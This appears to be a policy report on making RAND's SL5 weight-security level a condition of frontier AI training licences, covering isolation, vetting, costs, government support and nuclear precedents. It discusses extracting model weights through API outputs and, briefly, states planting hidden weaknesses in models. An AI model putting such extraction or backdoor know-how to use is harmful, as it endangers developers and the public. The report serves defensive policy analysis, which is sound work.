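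Thiergart and colleagues suggest that distributed training might still work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, if couriers carried updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day. They call this speculative. They also leave open whether two encryption devices from different suppliers, used in series, could make a fast long-distance link safe enough. If not, the rule may prevent distributed training, and a developer would need a single site with enough power and chips for the whole run.

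### How isolation slows research

Once the site is built, the developer's staff have to work in it. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously, and that many of them needed it for their jobs. They included model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model.

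He used a simple calculation to show the danger. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two-in-three chance of a leak. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

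A developer can reduce this conflict by giving researchers programs for routine tasks that security staff have already checked. These programs let researchers query the model but not copy it. Nevo's team heard complaints about this approach from employees who wanted to run their own code.

The company could instead let researchers run any code on a secure server and restrict how much data comes back. Nevo suggested a limit of 100 bits per second, arguing that people can't take in information faster than that. At that speed, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 5,000 years, but downloading a one-megabyte picture of a graph would take 22 hours. If the server sent only the numbers behind the graph, say 200 values of 16 bits each, they would arrive in about half a minute and the researcher's own computer could draw the graph. So the limit is tolerable if the developer first rebuilds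 many of its everyday tools. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought them very useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

A few tasks may need unrestricted access to large amounts of weight data. Some interpretability researchers say their work does, though others disagree. For such work, Nevo proposed a secure room where researchers could do anything with the weights except take the data out.

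The Task Force tries to limit the damage to research by keeping the weight enclaves small. Most research, including experiments run by AI models, would take place on the wider SL5 network, which is also cut off from the outside but has looser rules. As models take over more of the research, people's slow access to the weights may matter less. Staff would still have to do this work in protected buildings, on machines with no internet connection.

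Repairs would also be slower. RAND puts security ahead of availability at SL5, so an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. No developer seems to have published a measurement of how much these restrictions would slow its research, though Anthropic's prototype isolated environments might eventually provide one. As an illustration, if isolation cut the pace of research by a fifth, work that now takes twelve months would take fifteen.

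### Selling access to an isolated model

An AI company earns money by letting customers send requests to its models over the internet, and this is the part of its business that fits SL5 worst. RAND hoped for something like a hardware security module, a sealed device that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. The device uses a key without revealing it. A version for AI would answer customers' requests while keeping the weights inside.

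RAND's 2026 inference centre comes closer to this, but its limited connectivity would suit a government department better than millions of subscribers. SL5 also requires the model's calculations to take a constant time, because small variations in timing can leak information about them. Every request would then take as long as the slowest one, so customers would probably get slower or more expensive answers.

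Even a sealed device has to output answers, and these reveal something about the weights. Some experts Nevo consulted thought it would be trivial for an attacker to reconstruct a model from its answers, while others thought it mathematically impossible. The second group pointed out that nobody can recover ten trillion bits of weights from only a billion bits of answers, but Nevo estimated that ChatGPT was producing at least 100 billion bits a day.

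He also thought that a thief might need only part of the model. Developers can often store weights at a quarter of their normal precision with little loss, and some models consist of several specialist sections, so a thief might want only one section in eight. Together these would reduce ten trillion bits to about 313 billion. An attacker who posed as enough users to receive a tenth of ChatGPT's answers would collect that many bits in about a month. Nobody knows how to turn so many answers back into weights, so the calculation shows only that the amount of data is no obstacle. The nearest public example is an academic attack that recovered one layer of some OpenAI models through the ordinary customer interface.

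A developer could slow an attacker by restricting how much each customer receives, but would then have less to sell. The Task Force expects sales to matter less as developers come to value their models more for internal research. If a licence applied SL5 to the finished model as well as to training, a company that still depends on subscriptions could lose more in sales than it spends on security.

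### What the bill might be

No audited or itemised estimate of the cost of SL5 appears to be public. IFP says full-scale facilities would require "tens of billions in funding", but it does not say how many facilities this would pay for or how it arrived at the sum. The sum may also include the AI chips, which a developer would have to buy with or without SL5, in which case the extra cost of security could be a fairly small part of the total.

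Ladish guessed that a developer would need to spend about a third of its total budget on security, and warned that the guess was not well calibrated. At that share, a company with $30 billion to spend in a year would put $10 billion into security, leaving $20 billion for everything else. A rival without the same obligation could spend the full $30 billion on chips and researchers. Ladish therefore expected commercial incentives to lead companies to reach SL3 or perhaps SL4, but not SL5.

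Neither figure is a check on the other, because one is the price of building sites and the other is a share of a company's spending. Neither includes lost research time or lost sales. To estimate the cost of an SL5 condition, a regulator could ask for the price difference between an ordinary training site and an SL5 site of the same size, and for a measurement of the productivity lost. Any answer will be guesswork until somebody builds at least a prototype.

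### Would it work?

All these estimates assume that SL5 measures would stop the attackers they are meant to stop. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. They were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5, with some satisfied with SL3 and others who thought OC5 attackers could not be stopped.

If SL3 is enough, a licence that demands SL5 would make developers spend years and perhaps billions of dollars on protection they don't need. If nothing can stop an OC5 operation, the licence would require something impossible, although the extra measures could still defeat the less ambitious operations that states run much more often. The case for an SL5 condition depends on SL3 being too weak and on OC5 operations being possible to stop, as RAND's cautious definition of SL5 implies.

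RAND did not report which experts held which view. Of the 32 it lists, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were security specialists in government. At the top two levels, experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. An expert who would have to work under these measures might reasonably give more weight to those harms than one who has spent a career watching states break into networks.

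The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which ones contributed most to security. This makes it hard to design a cheaper SL5, because a regulator has no agreed way to tell whether, say, the most expensive tenth of the measures could be dropped. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software won't protect the weights if an intelligence service can recruit the person who guards the drives. To deal with such uncertainty, RAND's benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security at SL5, twice as many as at SL4.

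There was overwhelming agreement that developers need sound basic security and that confidential computing is a strategic next step. Nevo was surprised by how widespread enthusiasm for it was in the industry. He still warned against treating it as a complete solution, because it doesn't protect against a corrupt hardware supplier or the people who decide which code counts as trusted.

Testing could settle some of this. A developer can hire a red team, a group of specialists who try to break in, but no company can give its testers a billion dollars and several years. Nevo suggested giving them advantages instead, such as stolen passwords, a description of the defences, and a few cards that each stand in for a secret software flaw and let them past one barrier. If they reached the weights, the developer could not dismiss the result as unrealistic, because it gave them those advantages on the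 grounds that a state would have them.

If the testers failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an intelligence service may know methods that the testers do not. For example, several governments knew around the time of the Second World War that they could recover information from the stray electromagnetic signals of electronic equipment, but the first unclassified research on the technique appeared in 1985.

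## What can only a government supply?

A company with enough money can buy most of the construction and equipment that SL5 calls for. It can also run background checks and certify its own buildings, though these checks and certifications are weaker than a government's. It needs a government's agreement to get classified warnings about foreign spies, an intelligence agency's attack tools, and some of the military technology that protects hardware. A government could provide all of these to a private company on the company's own property. A developer that needed them would depend on the state, but that alone would not make its work a government-owned or government-run project.

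### Sorting the measures

The table sorts the main measures by who can supply them. Most come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues or from IFP's proposal for a national effort on AI security.

| What SL5 needs | What a company can do alone | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings, vestibules, alarms | Pay specialist builders | Accreditation by an official with no stake in the company |
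| Encrypted links between sites | Buy commercial encryption devices | Devices that the US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for classified information |
| Chips that resist tampering | Press the chipmaker for better features | Restricted anti-tamper technology |
| Trustworthy staff | Check lawfully available records, interview references | Searches of government and intelligence files |
| Knowledge of who is attacking | Study its own network, buy commercial reports | Warnings from intelligence on the attackers |
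| Evidence that the defences work | Hire commercial testers | Testers with an intelligence agency's methods |
| Defence against armed attack | Hire guards | Police and armed forces |

Some of this help would last even if a developer's relations with the government soured. If the government had licensed an anti-tamper design to a chipmaker, for example, the developer could go on buying the chips. But a developer needs background investigations for as long as it hires people, and warnings for as long as it has adversaries. If an agency stopped providing them, the developer could be unable to meet the terms of its licence.

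Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a similar distinction when they studied how to protect a developer's methods. They concluded that the two highest levels of protection might require support from the national security community, and that some measures might be impossible without it. Vetting to a government standard is on their list of demanding measures. The people they consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, so vetting is a sensible place to start.

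### Background investigations

An applicant for a US security clearance fills in a long questionnaire called the SF-86. An investigator checks the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether to trust the applicant. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires agencies to train both investigators and adjudicators.

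Thiergart and colleagues copy this procedure as far as a company can. Every employee completes a "Private SF-86", which the company checks against sources a private employer may lawfully use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for staff at the lowest of the five sensitivity levels and every 13 months for those at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at the fourth level and above must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

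The company can ask the same questions as the government, but it has fewer ways to catch or punish a lie. It can't search an intelligence agency's files for the applicant's name. Lying on the real SF-86 is a federal crime, but an applicant who lies on the private version may only lose a job. Employment and privacy laws also limit what a company may do. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether their monitoring is feasible in states with strict rules, such as California, where several frontier developers are based. IFP thinks adequate screening may need exceptions from employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, as a precedent.

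Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that private vetting is enough, so the draft also relies on other controls, such as requiring two people to authorise any sensitive operation on the weights.

A company can make up for weaker vetting by giving fewer people access to the weights, though this would hinder research, as already discussed. In Nevo's example of 50 employees who each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that nobody did was 36%. If government investigations halved each employee's risk to 1%, that chance would rise to about 61%. If the company instead kept its own weaker vetting but cut the number of people with access from 50 to 20, it would rise to about 67%. Combining the investigations with the smaller group would raise it to about 82%.

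This calculation treats the employees as independent, which may be too optimistic if the attacker is a state. RAND describes intelligence services that recruit and train people before they apply for sensitive jobs. Employers in a field tend to look for similar candidates, so a service can use the same pool of agents against several companies and might have more than one agent at the same company.

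Government vetting also fails. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, whom it calls the most damaging spy in FBI history. An investigation mainly looks at an applicant's past, so it can miss someone who answers every question honestly but whom a foreign service may approach years later. RAND points out that the recruiter need not admit whom he works for. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the recruiter could pose as a campaigner with a plan to slow it down.

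The vetting files are also worth stealing. Hackers based in China obtained tens of millions of SF-86 records from the US Office of Personnel Management after stealing a credential from a subcontractor. A developer that collected Private SF-86 forms would hold similar information about fewer people, the ones with the most access to its weights, and would have to protect the forms almost as carefully as the model.

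### Why a company can't simply apply for clearances

A developer that wants government vetting for its whole staff cannot order it. According to another RAND report, an applicant for a security clearance must need classified information for official duties and have a US agency as sponsor. Weights that a company trained with its own money are not classified, so guarding them doesn't qualify an engineer for a clearance. Canada has a comparable rule. Under Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 4*, on personnel screening, a company security officer who requests a screening without a valid requirement risks their own clearance.

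A government could get round this by giving the developer a classified contract, one of the options Thiergart and colleagues mention. The engineers would then need classified information for their work, so an agency could sponsor them for clearances. But this would be an odd way to protect the weights, because the clearances would depend on a contract that might have little to do with the weights and might end before the model became obsolete.

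Alternatively, a legislature could require people to hold a clearance to handle frontier weights, without declaring the weights a state secret or taking them from their owner. Clearances already cover more than information in the nuclear field, where the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* order defines a clearance as eligibility for access to classified information or to special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The order applies to contractors' employees as well as civil servants.

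The government could also check the company's vetting programme and leave individual decisions to the company. Britain has a similar scheme for its contractors. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) sets out a framework for screening workers before formal vetting, monitoring them, and assessing insider threats. A licensing body might find this easier than investigating thousands of AI researchers itself, though it would do little to give the company access to intelligence files.

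The greatest difficulty is nationality. The United States grants clearances, with few exceptions, only to its own citizens, but frontier developers recruit worldwide and have offices abroad. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens and international offices as an unresolved question. A developer could reserve the weight enclaves for cleared citizens and let everyone else work on the wider SL5 network, but some of its best engineers might then be unable to do the jobs it hired them for.

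Clearances also take time. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), one speaker traced the old US vetting system to the 1940s and 1950s, when people who got a clearance usually stayed for life. The system relied on paper forms, in-person interviews and reinvestigations at fixed intervals, and people waited far too long. The government has spent about a decade reforming it. AI researchers often move between companies, and a newly hired engineer who waited a year for a clearance could miss a whole generation of models.

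### Warnings about foreign spies

A company sees an attack only when it reaches the company's network or staff, but an intelligence agency watching the attacker may know about it months earlier. IFP wants US agencies to collect intelligence specifically on state threats to AI systems and to send companies regular and emergency reports. It also proposes faster security clearances for key employees, because many of these reports would be classified.

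INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security community, said in a paper on technology theft that few organisations have the resources to counter determined and well-funded foreign adversaries, even when they know the risk. It was most worried about small businesses and universities. A frontier developer can afford a large security team, but that team cannot lawfully read a foreign intelligence service's messages.

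Secrecy limits how useful a warning is. An agency might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign service has recruited an engineer at an AI company. The company's security chief has a clearance and can read the warning, but he can't tell the engineer's manager why he wants to cut off the engineer's access. If he cuts it off at once, the foreign service may guess that someone has read its messages, so the agency has a reason to delay the warning or make it vague. A government-run project would make the conversation with the manager easier, since the manager would probably have a clearance too, but the agency would still want to protect its source.

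Two proposals would make such warnings more routine without requiring the government to own anything. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 IAPS memo, Rosen and Covino suggest that ODNI set up channels at suitable levels of classification for sending threat information to industry, modelled on an existing programme for critical infrastructure. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government formally designate frontier AI as critical infrastructure, which would give developers federal threat intelligence and rapid help after an incident.

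### Red teams with state-grade methods

IFP proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA carry out quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, using methods that commercial red teams lack. The agencies would exploit software flaws unknown to the manufacturers, break into buildings, deceive staff, and test what a rogue employee could do with genuine passwords. The developer would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

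This testing could make the agencies lose some of their tools. Once they use a secret flaw against a company, the company learns of it and has to fix it. The software's maker will probably hear about it soon and repair it for everybody, including the foreign governments the agencies had been spying on. The agencies would therefore have a reason to hold back their best tools, so a developer that passed would know only that it could resist the tools they were willing to lose.

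Moving the work into a government laboratory wouldn't remove this conflict. The laboratory would still depend on commercial chips and software that foreign governments also use, and fixing a flaw in them could reveal it to others. An agency could instead tell the testers what such a flaw would let them do, without showing them the flaw. This would resemble the cards that Nevo proposed, but it would be based on what intelligence services can do rather than what outsiders imagine.

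Some methods would be easier to share. IFP wants the NSA's software assurance centre to refine its techniques for finding flaws in code and pass them on to frontier developers. Developers could keep using these techniques on their own software after the agency had left, and the agency wouldn't have to reveal any particular flaw.

### Restricted technology

According to IFP, the US government has declined to share some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. This technology should make hardware harder to open, probe or alter without damaging it. Current commercial AI chips are poorly protected against such tampering, as the previous section described. IFP recommends that agencies license or release what they can and fund work to fit it into ordinary chip designs. It also suggests a government test site where specialists would try to break into AI hardware.

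Releasing the technology would be risky because chipmakers sell to customers around the world, and a foreign intelligence service could buy a chip and take it apart to learn how the protection works. The government might insist on a separate version for approved customers, which would cost more and perhaps arrive later. If it wouldn't let the technology leave government property, SL5 training might have to take place on a government site. This is the only item in the table that could plausibly force such a move, and it's not clear that SL5 depends on technology that sensitive.

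Encryption raises a similar issue. The SL5 draft accepts commercial devices that meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a public standard, but leaves open whether they are strong enough against the attackers it has in mind. The alternative is Type 1 equipment, which the NSA certifies for classified information and whose distribution it controls. Cleared contractors can use it for government work, so even here the state could supply it to a private site.

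A developer outside the United States would also have reason to hesitate before accepting sealed security equipment from an American agency, since it would have to trust the agency not to spy through the equipment. RAND recounts how the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades obtained classified information from dozens of countries that trusted its products.

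### Who certifies the building

A developer can find the money and skilled contractors to build a SCIF. A real SCIF must also be accredited, meaning the government judges that the finished building meets the standard. The SL5 draft leaves that judgement to the company's own security chief. The draft's appendix includes the question of whether this kind of self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

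A security chief who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to reject a building that has already cost billions of dollars. He may also have little experience of how spies have got past the security of similar buildings. If training required a licence, these gaps would be among the easier ones to close. The licensing body could send its own inspectors or borrow accreditors from an intelligence agency, and the company would still own the building.

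### Private companies that already guard state secrets

The defence industry shows that clearances and accreditation don't require state ownership. Companies with private shareholders do classified work in their own buildings, with their own employees, under the National Industrial Security Program (32 CFR Part 117). FISWG's *Standard Practice Procedures*, a template for cleared contractors, begins with a statement from company management that the firm has a security agreement with the Department of Defense. The agreement gives the firm access to classified information, and management and employees share responsibility for protecting it.

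The legal arrangements for a private SL5 developer therefore largely exist. But defence contractors usually protect secrets that belong to the government, which is also their customer and pays for security through the contract price. An AI developer owns its weights and earns much of its money from the public, so it would have to pay for security another way. Defence contractors also employ mainly citizens, who stay on projects for years, so the waiting and the nationality rules are easier for them to manage.

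The precedent also doesn't show that contractor security would stop an OC5 operation. RAND lists the Pentagon among the many US government departments affected by the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got in through a supplier's software. Even if a licensing body admitted AI developers to the industrial security programme, the programme's requirements might fall short of SL5.

### Laboratories that contractors run

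The Department of Energy's order requires employees of the contractors that run its laboratories to hold the same kinds of clearance as federal employees with the same access. Government sites can therefore use staff from outside the civil service, but this arrangement is not evidence that contractor staff can be trusted only at state-owned sites.

Government ownership also doesn't mean that everyone inside has a clearance. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025) describes an open research environment with visitors, contractors and employees from around the world. The laboratory works under the same departmental order as sites that handle nuclear weapons, but it can stay open because it doesn't give everyone access to sensitive material. A frontier developer would find that separation harder to copy, since its foreign researchers often work with its most sensitive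 asset every day.

AI companies have already begun to work with these laboratories. According to CSIS, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. The arrangement leaves OpenAI a private company, but it covers only finished models, and running one doesn't show that a laboratory could host the training of the next. CSIS also warns that these partnerships give attackers more ways in. Classified weapons systems run on air-gapped networks, which can still be breached, and the unclassified research systems around them are less protected.

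### Private plants that hold weapons-usable uranium

The closest precedent for a security condition on a licence comes from the nuclear fuel industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses two private plants, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, to hold uranium enriched enough for use in a nuclear weapon. Both make fuel for the Navy's reactors. The government lets private companies hold material that a hostile state or terrorist group would like to steal, as long as they meet strict conditions.

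The companies provide armed guards and physical barriers. The NRC defines the attack that each plant must be able to defeat and tests the guards in mock assaults. Workers with access to the uranium need federal approval. This is the mildest form of state backing considered here, because the government vets workers and tests security but doesn't own the plant. A similar division of labour could work for AI, with a public body deciding which attacks a training site must survive and sending people to attempt them.

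But a thief has to carry uranium away, and an inspector can weigh what is left, whereas a thief can copy weights without removing anything. The fuel plants also have a government customer that needs the product and will pay to protect it. Their manufacturing methods change slowly enough for an inspector to keep up, while an AI developer may rebuild much of its software during a single licence period.

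The threats also differ in size. The NRC expects the plants to defeat an armed group that may have help from an insider. An SL5 licence would require a developer to resist almost everything that a hostile government could do over several years with a billion dollars, which the NRC doesn't ask of the plants.

### Reactors and enemy states

US nuclear law limits how far a private licensee must defend itself against a foreign state. Under 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a reactor licence need not provide design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protecting against attacks, including sabotage, by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person.

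The rule dates from 1967. An objector to two planned reactors at Turkey Point in Florida had argued that their design should protect against an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, disagreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Defending the country against its enemies is the government's job, but the owner still has to guard the reactor against lesser threats that the regulator defines.

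Applied to AI, the same principle would count against making SL5 a licence condition. It suggests that a company should have to stop criminals, insiders and perhaps the routine operations of foreign intelligence services, while the state takes responsibility for those services' most determined operations. This is hard to dispute for armed attack, since no sensible licence would require an AI company to hold off an army. RAND includes military takeover among its attack methods and notes that soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

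The principle works less well for espionage. A missile strike on a reactor is an act of war, and the prospect of retaliation helps to deter it. A theft of weights may never be discovered, in which case the government can't retaliate. The armed forces also defend the country's airspace without being asked by a reactor's owner, but no agency routinely defends companies' internal networks against foreign hackers, and many companies would object if one did. If lawmakers excused developers from defending against OC5 operations without giving that task to anyone else, the weights would be as exposed as before.

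The nuclear rules also set a precedent for writing such a division into law. A licence could specify the attacks a developer must withstand alone, the protections the government must provide, and what happens if the government fails to provide them. Without that last clause, a developer could lose its licence because an agency was slow to process clearances.

### The 2026 proposals for helping private developers

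Recent proposals mostly assume that developers will stay private, and they ask the government to do more for them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. That goes further than offering help to companies that want it. A government could take on this responsibility by requiring security measures, paying for them or providing them itself, without having to own a developer.

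Rosen and Covino are more cautious about compulsion. They propose that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. The partnerships would be voluntary and would provide threat detection and analysis. They also ask the White House to speed up technical standards for high-security data centres and to set up a small pilot with industry that would run models securely and measure what this costs. If a licence later required SL5, developers might in practice have to join the NSA partnership, since one that declined would have trouble showing that it could detect the same attacks.

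IFP's plan is the most extensive. It includes most of the help described above, from red teams to clearances, and justifies public spending on the grounds that a company bears only part of the harm from theft or sabotage. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model to exploit in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. IFP would let companies or agencies use the resulting tools, but leaves open whether anyone should be required to use them. The plan departs from purely private development only in its last stage, which recommends full-scale SL5 sites owned by the government.

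Congress has considered a more modest step. According to the trade site ClearanceJobs, an intelligence authorisation act would instruct the Director of National Intelligence to engage with AI developers and researchers. This wouldn't oblige an agency to give anyone a security clearance or to share a warning, so a developer could not rely on it in a licence application.

All of these plans depend on agencies having enough capable people. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, reports that the US government has become less able to deal with risks to the AI supply chain. The government dissolved its Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents, and its civilian cybersecurity agency has had funding problems. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the legal research group LawAI, found that the vast majority of American AI security specialists work outside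 government, and that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a national security crisis.

Rosen and Covino would address this with a reserve of outside experts who already hold security clearances and could be called up in an emergency. Many of the best candidates work for the companies the government would be inspecting. Borrowing them to test a rival company's defences would create conflicts of interest, and hiring them permanently would leave their former employers with fewer people to protect the weights.

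## Would the requirement halt licensing or favour the largest companies?

If a licensing body required SL5 from its first day, it would have to refuse every applicant, because nobody has SL5. The requirement would act as a moratorium on frontier training with no known end date. Based on the goals and estimates already described, the first sites might qualify between 2028 and late 2031, or later.

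The moratorium would also end at different times for different companies. The first developer to finish an SL5 site would probably be one of the richest, and it could train alone until a second developer qualified. So the same rule could halt everyone for some years and then favour the largest companies.

### The case for accepting a halt

Some people would accept a long halt, arguing that a developer should not train a model it can't guard because nobody can undo a theft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for legislation published in June 2026, describes weights as valuable targets for well-resourced state attackers. In an essay the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

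He went further on 30 November. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he wants a qualified government agency to set capability thresholds and matching security requirements. The agency would block the training or deployment of any model too capable for the protections around it, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Because the agency would choose how much security to demand, the plan could lead to an SL5 condition or to something much weaker.

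Others want a halt for its own sake. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which is hostile to such measures. Supporters of a ban would probably not object if an SL5 condition stopped frontier training for five years.

IFP points out that an American developer that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. If a licence imposed the same condition on every American developer, none would lose ground to another by complying. A moratorium would also give developers a strong reason to build an SL5 site, since they couldn't train another frontier model without one.

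Anthropic has already delayed a training run partly for weight security. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 engineers to safety and security projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. He might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

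The delay shows that a leading company can survive holding back a training run for six weeks for security, but not that it could survive a halt of several years. Anthropic is also judging its own progress, and it doesn't expect to complete most of its company-wide hardening until July 2027. If training starts in January, the company will have accepted a lower standard than the one it is working towards, and one far below SL5. One critic on X, quoted by Hot Air, suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint.

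### The case against a halt

The main objection is that developers outside the regulator's reach would carry on training. Amodei estimates that American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Fraza's Ukrainian report on the delay, *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. A halt until 2029 would last more than twice as long as a twelve-month lead. President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If SL5 is meant to keep a hostile state from obtaining the most capable models, the rule fails when that state trains better ones itself.

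Chinese developers might not keep their pace, because some of their progress comes from distilling American models. Amodei argues in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them, and that China can't build more powerful models without American chips. If he is right, a halt in the United States would also slow the developers that depend on distillation, because they would have no new American models to distil. Once they caught up, they would have to advance with their own research and whatever chips they could get.

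Amodei has an interest in this claim because he wants tighter chip controls and a slower pace. But the claim bears on what the two sides would need to settle, which is how fast Chinese developers can advance without American chips and models. The faster they can, the more a halt would harm the United States. Amodei's proposals would reduce that harm by blocking chip exports and China's remote access to data centres. A government that imposed SL5 without such controls would take a much larger risk.

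The second objection is that a halt could reduce the revenue and investment that developers use to pay for security. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A company with contracts like these can't simply move its training budget into security, because it still owes money for the computers. During a halt, customers might also switch to newer foreign models, some of which cost far less to run.

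A halt could also save developers money. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an October 2026 attack on Amodei's proposals in The American Conservative, argues that a slower race would let the leading companies cut spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. With lower spending and their existing models still on sale, the big developers might have more cash for security in the first year of a halt. Over several years, the foreign competition would matter more, and a company with few customers would run out of money sooner than one with many.

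Investors would also have to believe that an SL5 site would get a licence. Because the decision would depend on an inspector's judgement, a company might spend billions on a site and still be refused. The licensing body could reduce this risk by publishing exact specifications and approving the design before construction begins. Staged deadlines might also help.

### Spreading a $30 billion facility

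Suppose that SL5 is achievable and that a training site costs $30 billion, an assumption chosen to fit IFP's "tens of billions". That cost is largely fixed, because a developer needs the isolated network, the shielded buildings and the guards whether it trains one model a year or five. It would therefore take up the smallest share of the budget at the company that spends most.

The table compares the assumed cost with what several companies spend, earn or raise. The capital spending figures are the companies' October guidance for 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. The figure for Anthropic's annual revenue is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Mistral, a French developer, raised €3 billion in its latest funding round, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. The table converts this amount at $1.15 to the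 euro.

| Company | Measure | Amount | $30 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capital spending, 2026 | $220 billion | 14% |
| Google | Capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 15% |
| Microsoft | Capital spending, 2026 | $170 billion | 18% |
| Meta | Capital spending, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 21–22% |
| Anthropic | Revenue, annualised | $68 billion | 44% |
| Mistral | Latest funding round | About $3.5 billion | About 870% |

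The comparison is rough because the measures differ. Revenue has to cover wages and computing as well as buildings, and a funding round has to last until the next one. But the gaps between the companies are too large for this to change their ranking. Amazon could build the site with about seven weeks of its capital spending. Mistral would need nearly nine funding rounds the size of its last, which was a European record, and the site would cost more than the €21 billion at which investors valued the company.

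A cheaper facility would lower all the percentages without changing the ratios between them. If most of the $30 billion went on chips that a developer would buy anyway, and security added only $3 billion, the extra cost would be 1.4% of Amazon's capital spending, 4.4% of Anthropic's revenue and 87% of Mistral's funding round, which would be easy for Anthropic to afford but not for Mistral.

Whether the requirement favours the largest companies depends on how much of its cost is fixed. If a developer spends S a year, and SL5 costs a fixed sum F plus a proportion v of that spending, the burden as a share of spending is F/S + v. The first term shrinks as the developer grows, but the second is the same for every developer. Ladish guesses that security would take a third of a developer's budget, which makes the whole cost proportional and would give the largest companies no advantage. Buildings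 and basic engineering are mostly fixed costs, while the costs of slower research and of shielding each additional rack are proportional. Nobody can say how the total divides between the two without an itemised estimate.

The largest spenders also have less room to increase spending than their budgets suggest. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated in cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November survey cited in the article, 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending.

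Anthropic can raise enough money to make the 44% less daunting. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. A $30 billion facility would take about half of that and add only about 3% to the spending Anthropic has already promised. The facility would be a serious expense for the leading AI companies, but it wouldn't be enough to drive them out.

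The price of chips and power might exclude smaller developers before an SL5 requirement does. It has already confined most frontier training to a few companies. By June 2026 OpenAI had raised $186 billion and Anthropic about $161 billion, against about $4 billion for Mistral, according to PitchBook figures in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, admits that the company doesn't yet have the best language models.

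But there may be a cheaper route to the frontier. Mensch told the *Financial Times* that the new money would give Mistral computing power comparable to that of the Chinese developers. One of them, Moonshot AI, released a model in November that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index, according to Hot Air. If a company can get that close with a few billion dollars of computing, a $30 billion secure site would cost several times as much as everything else it needed. The condition would then block the kind of developer that might have challenged the leaders.

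### The incumbency charge

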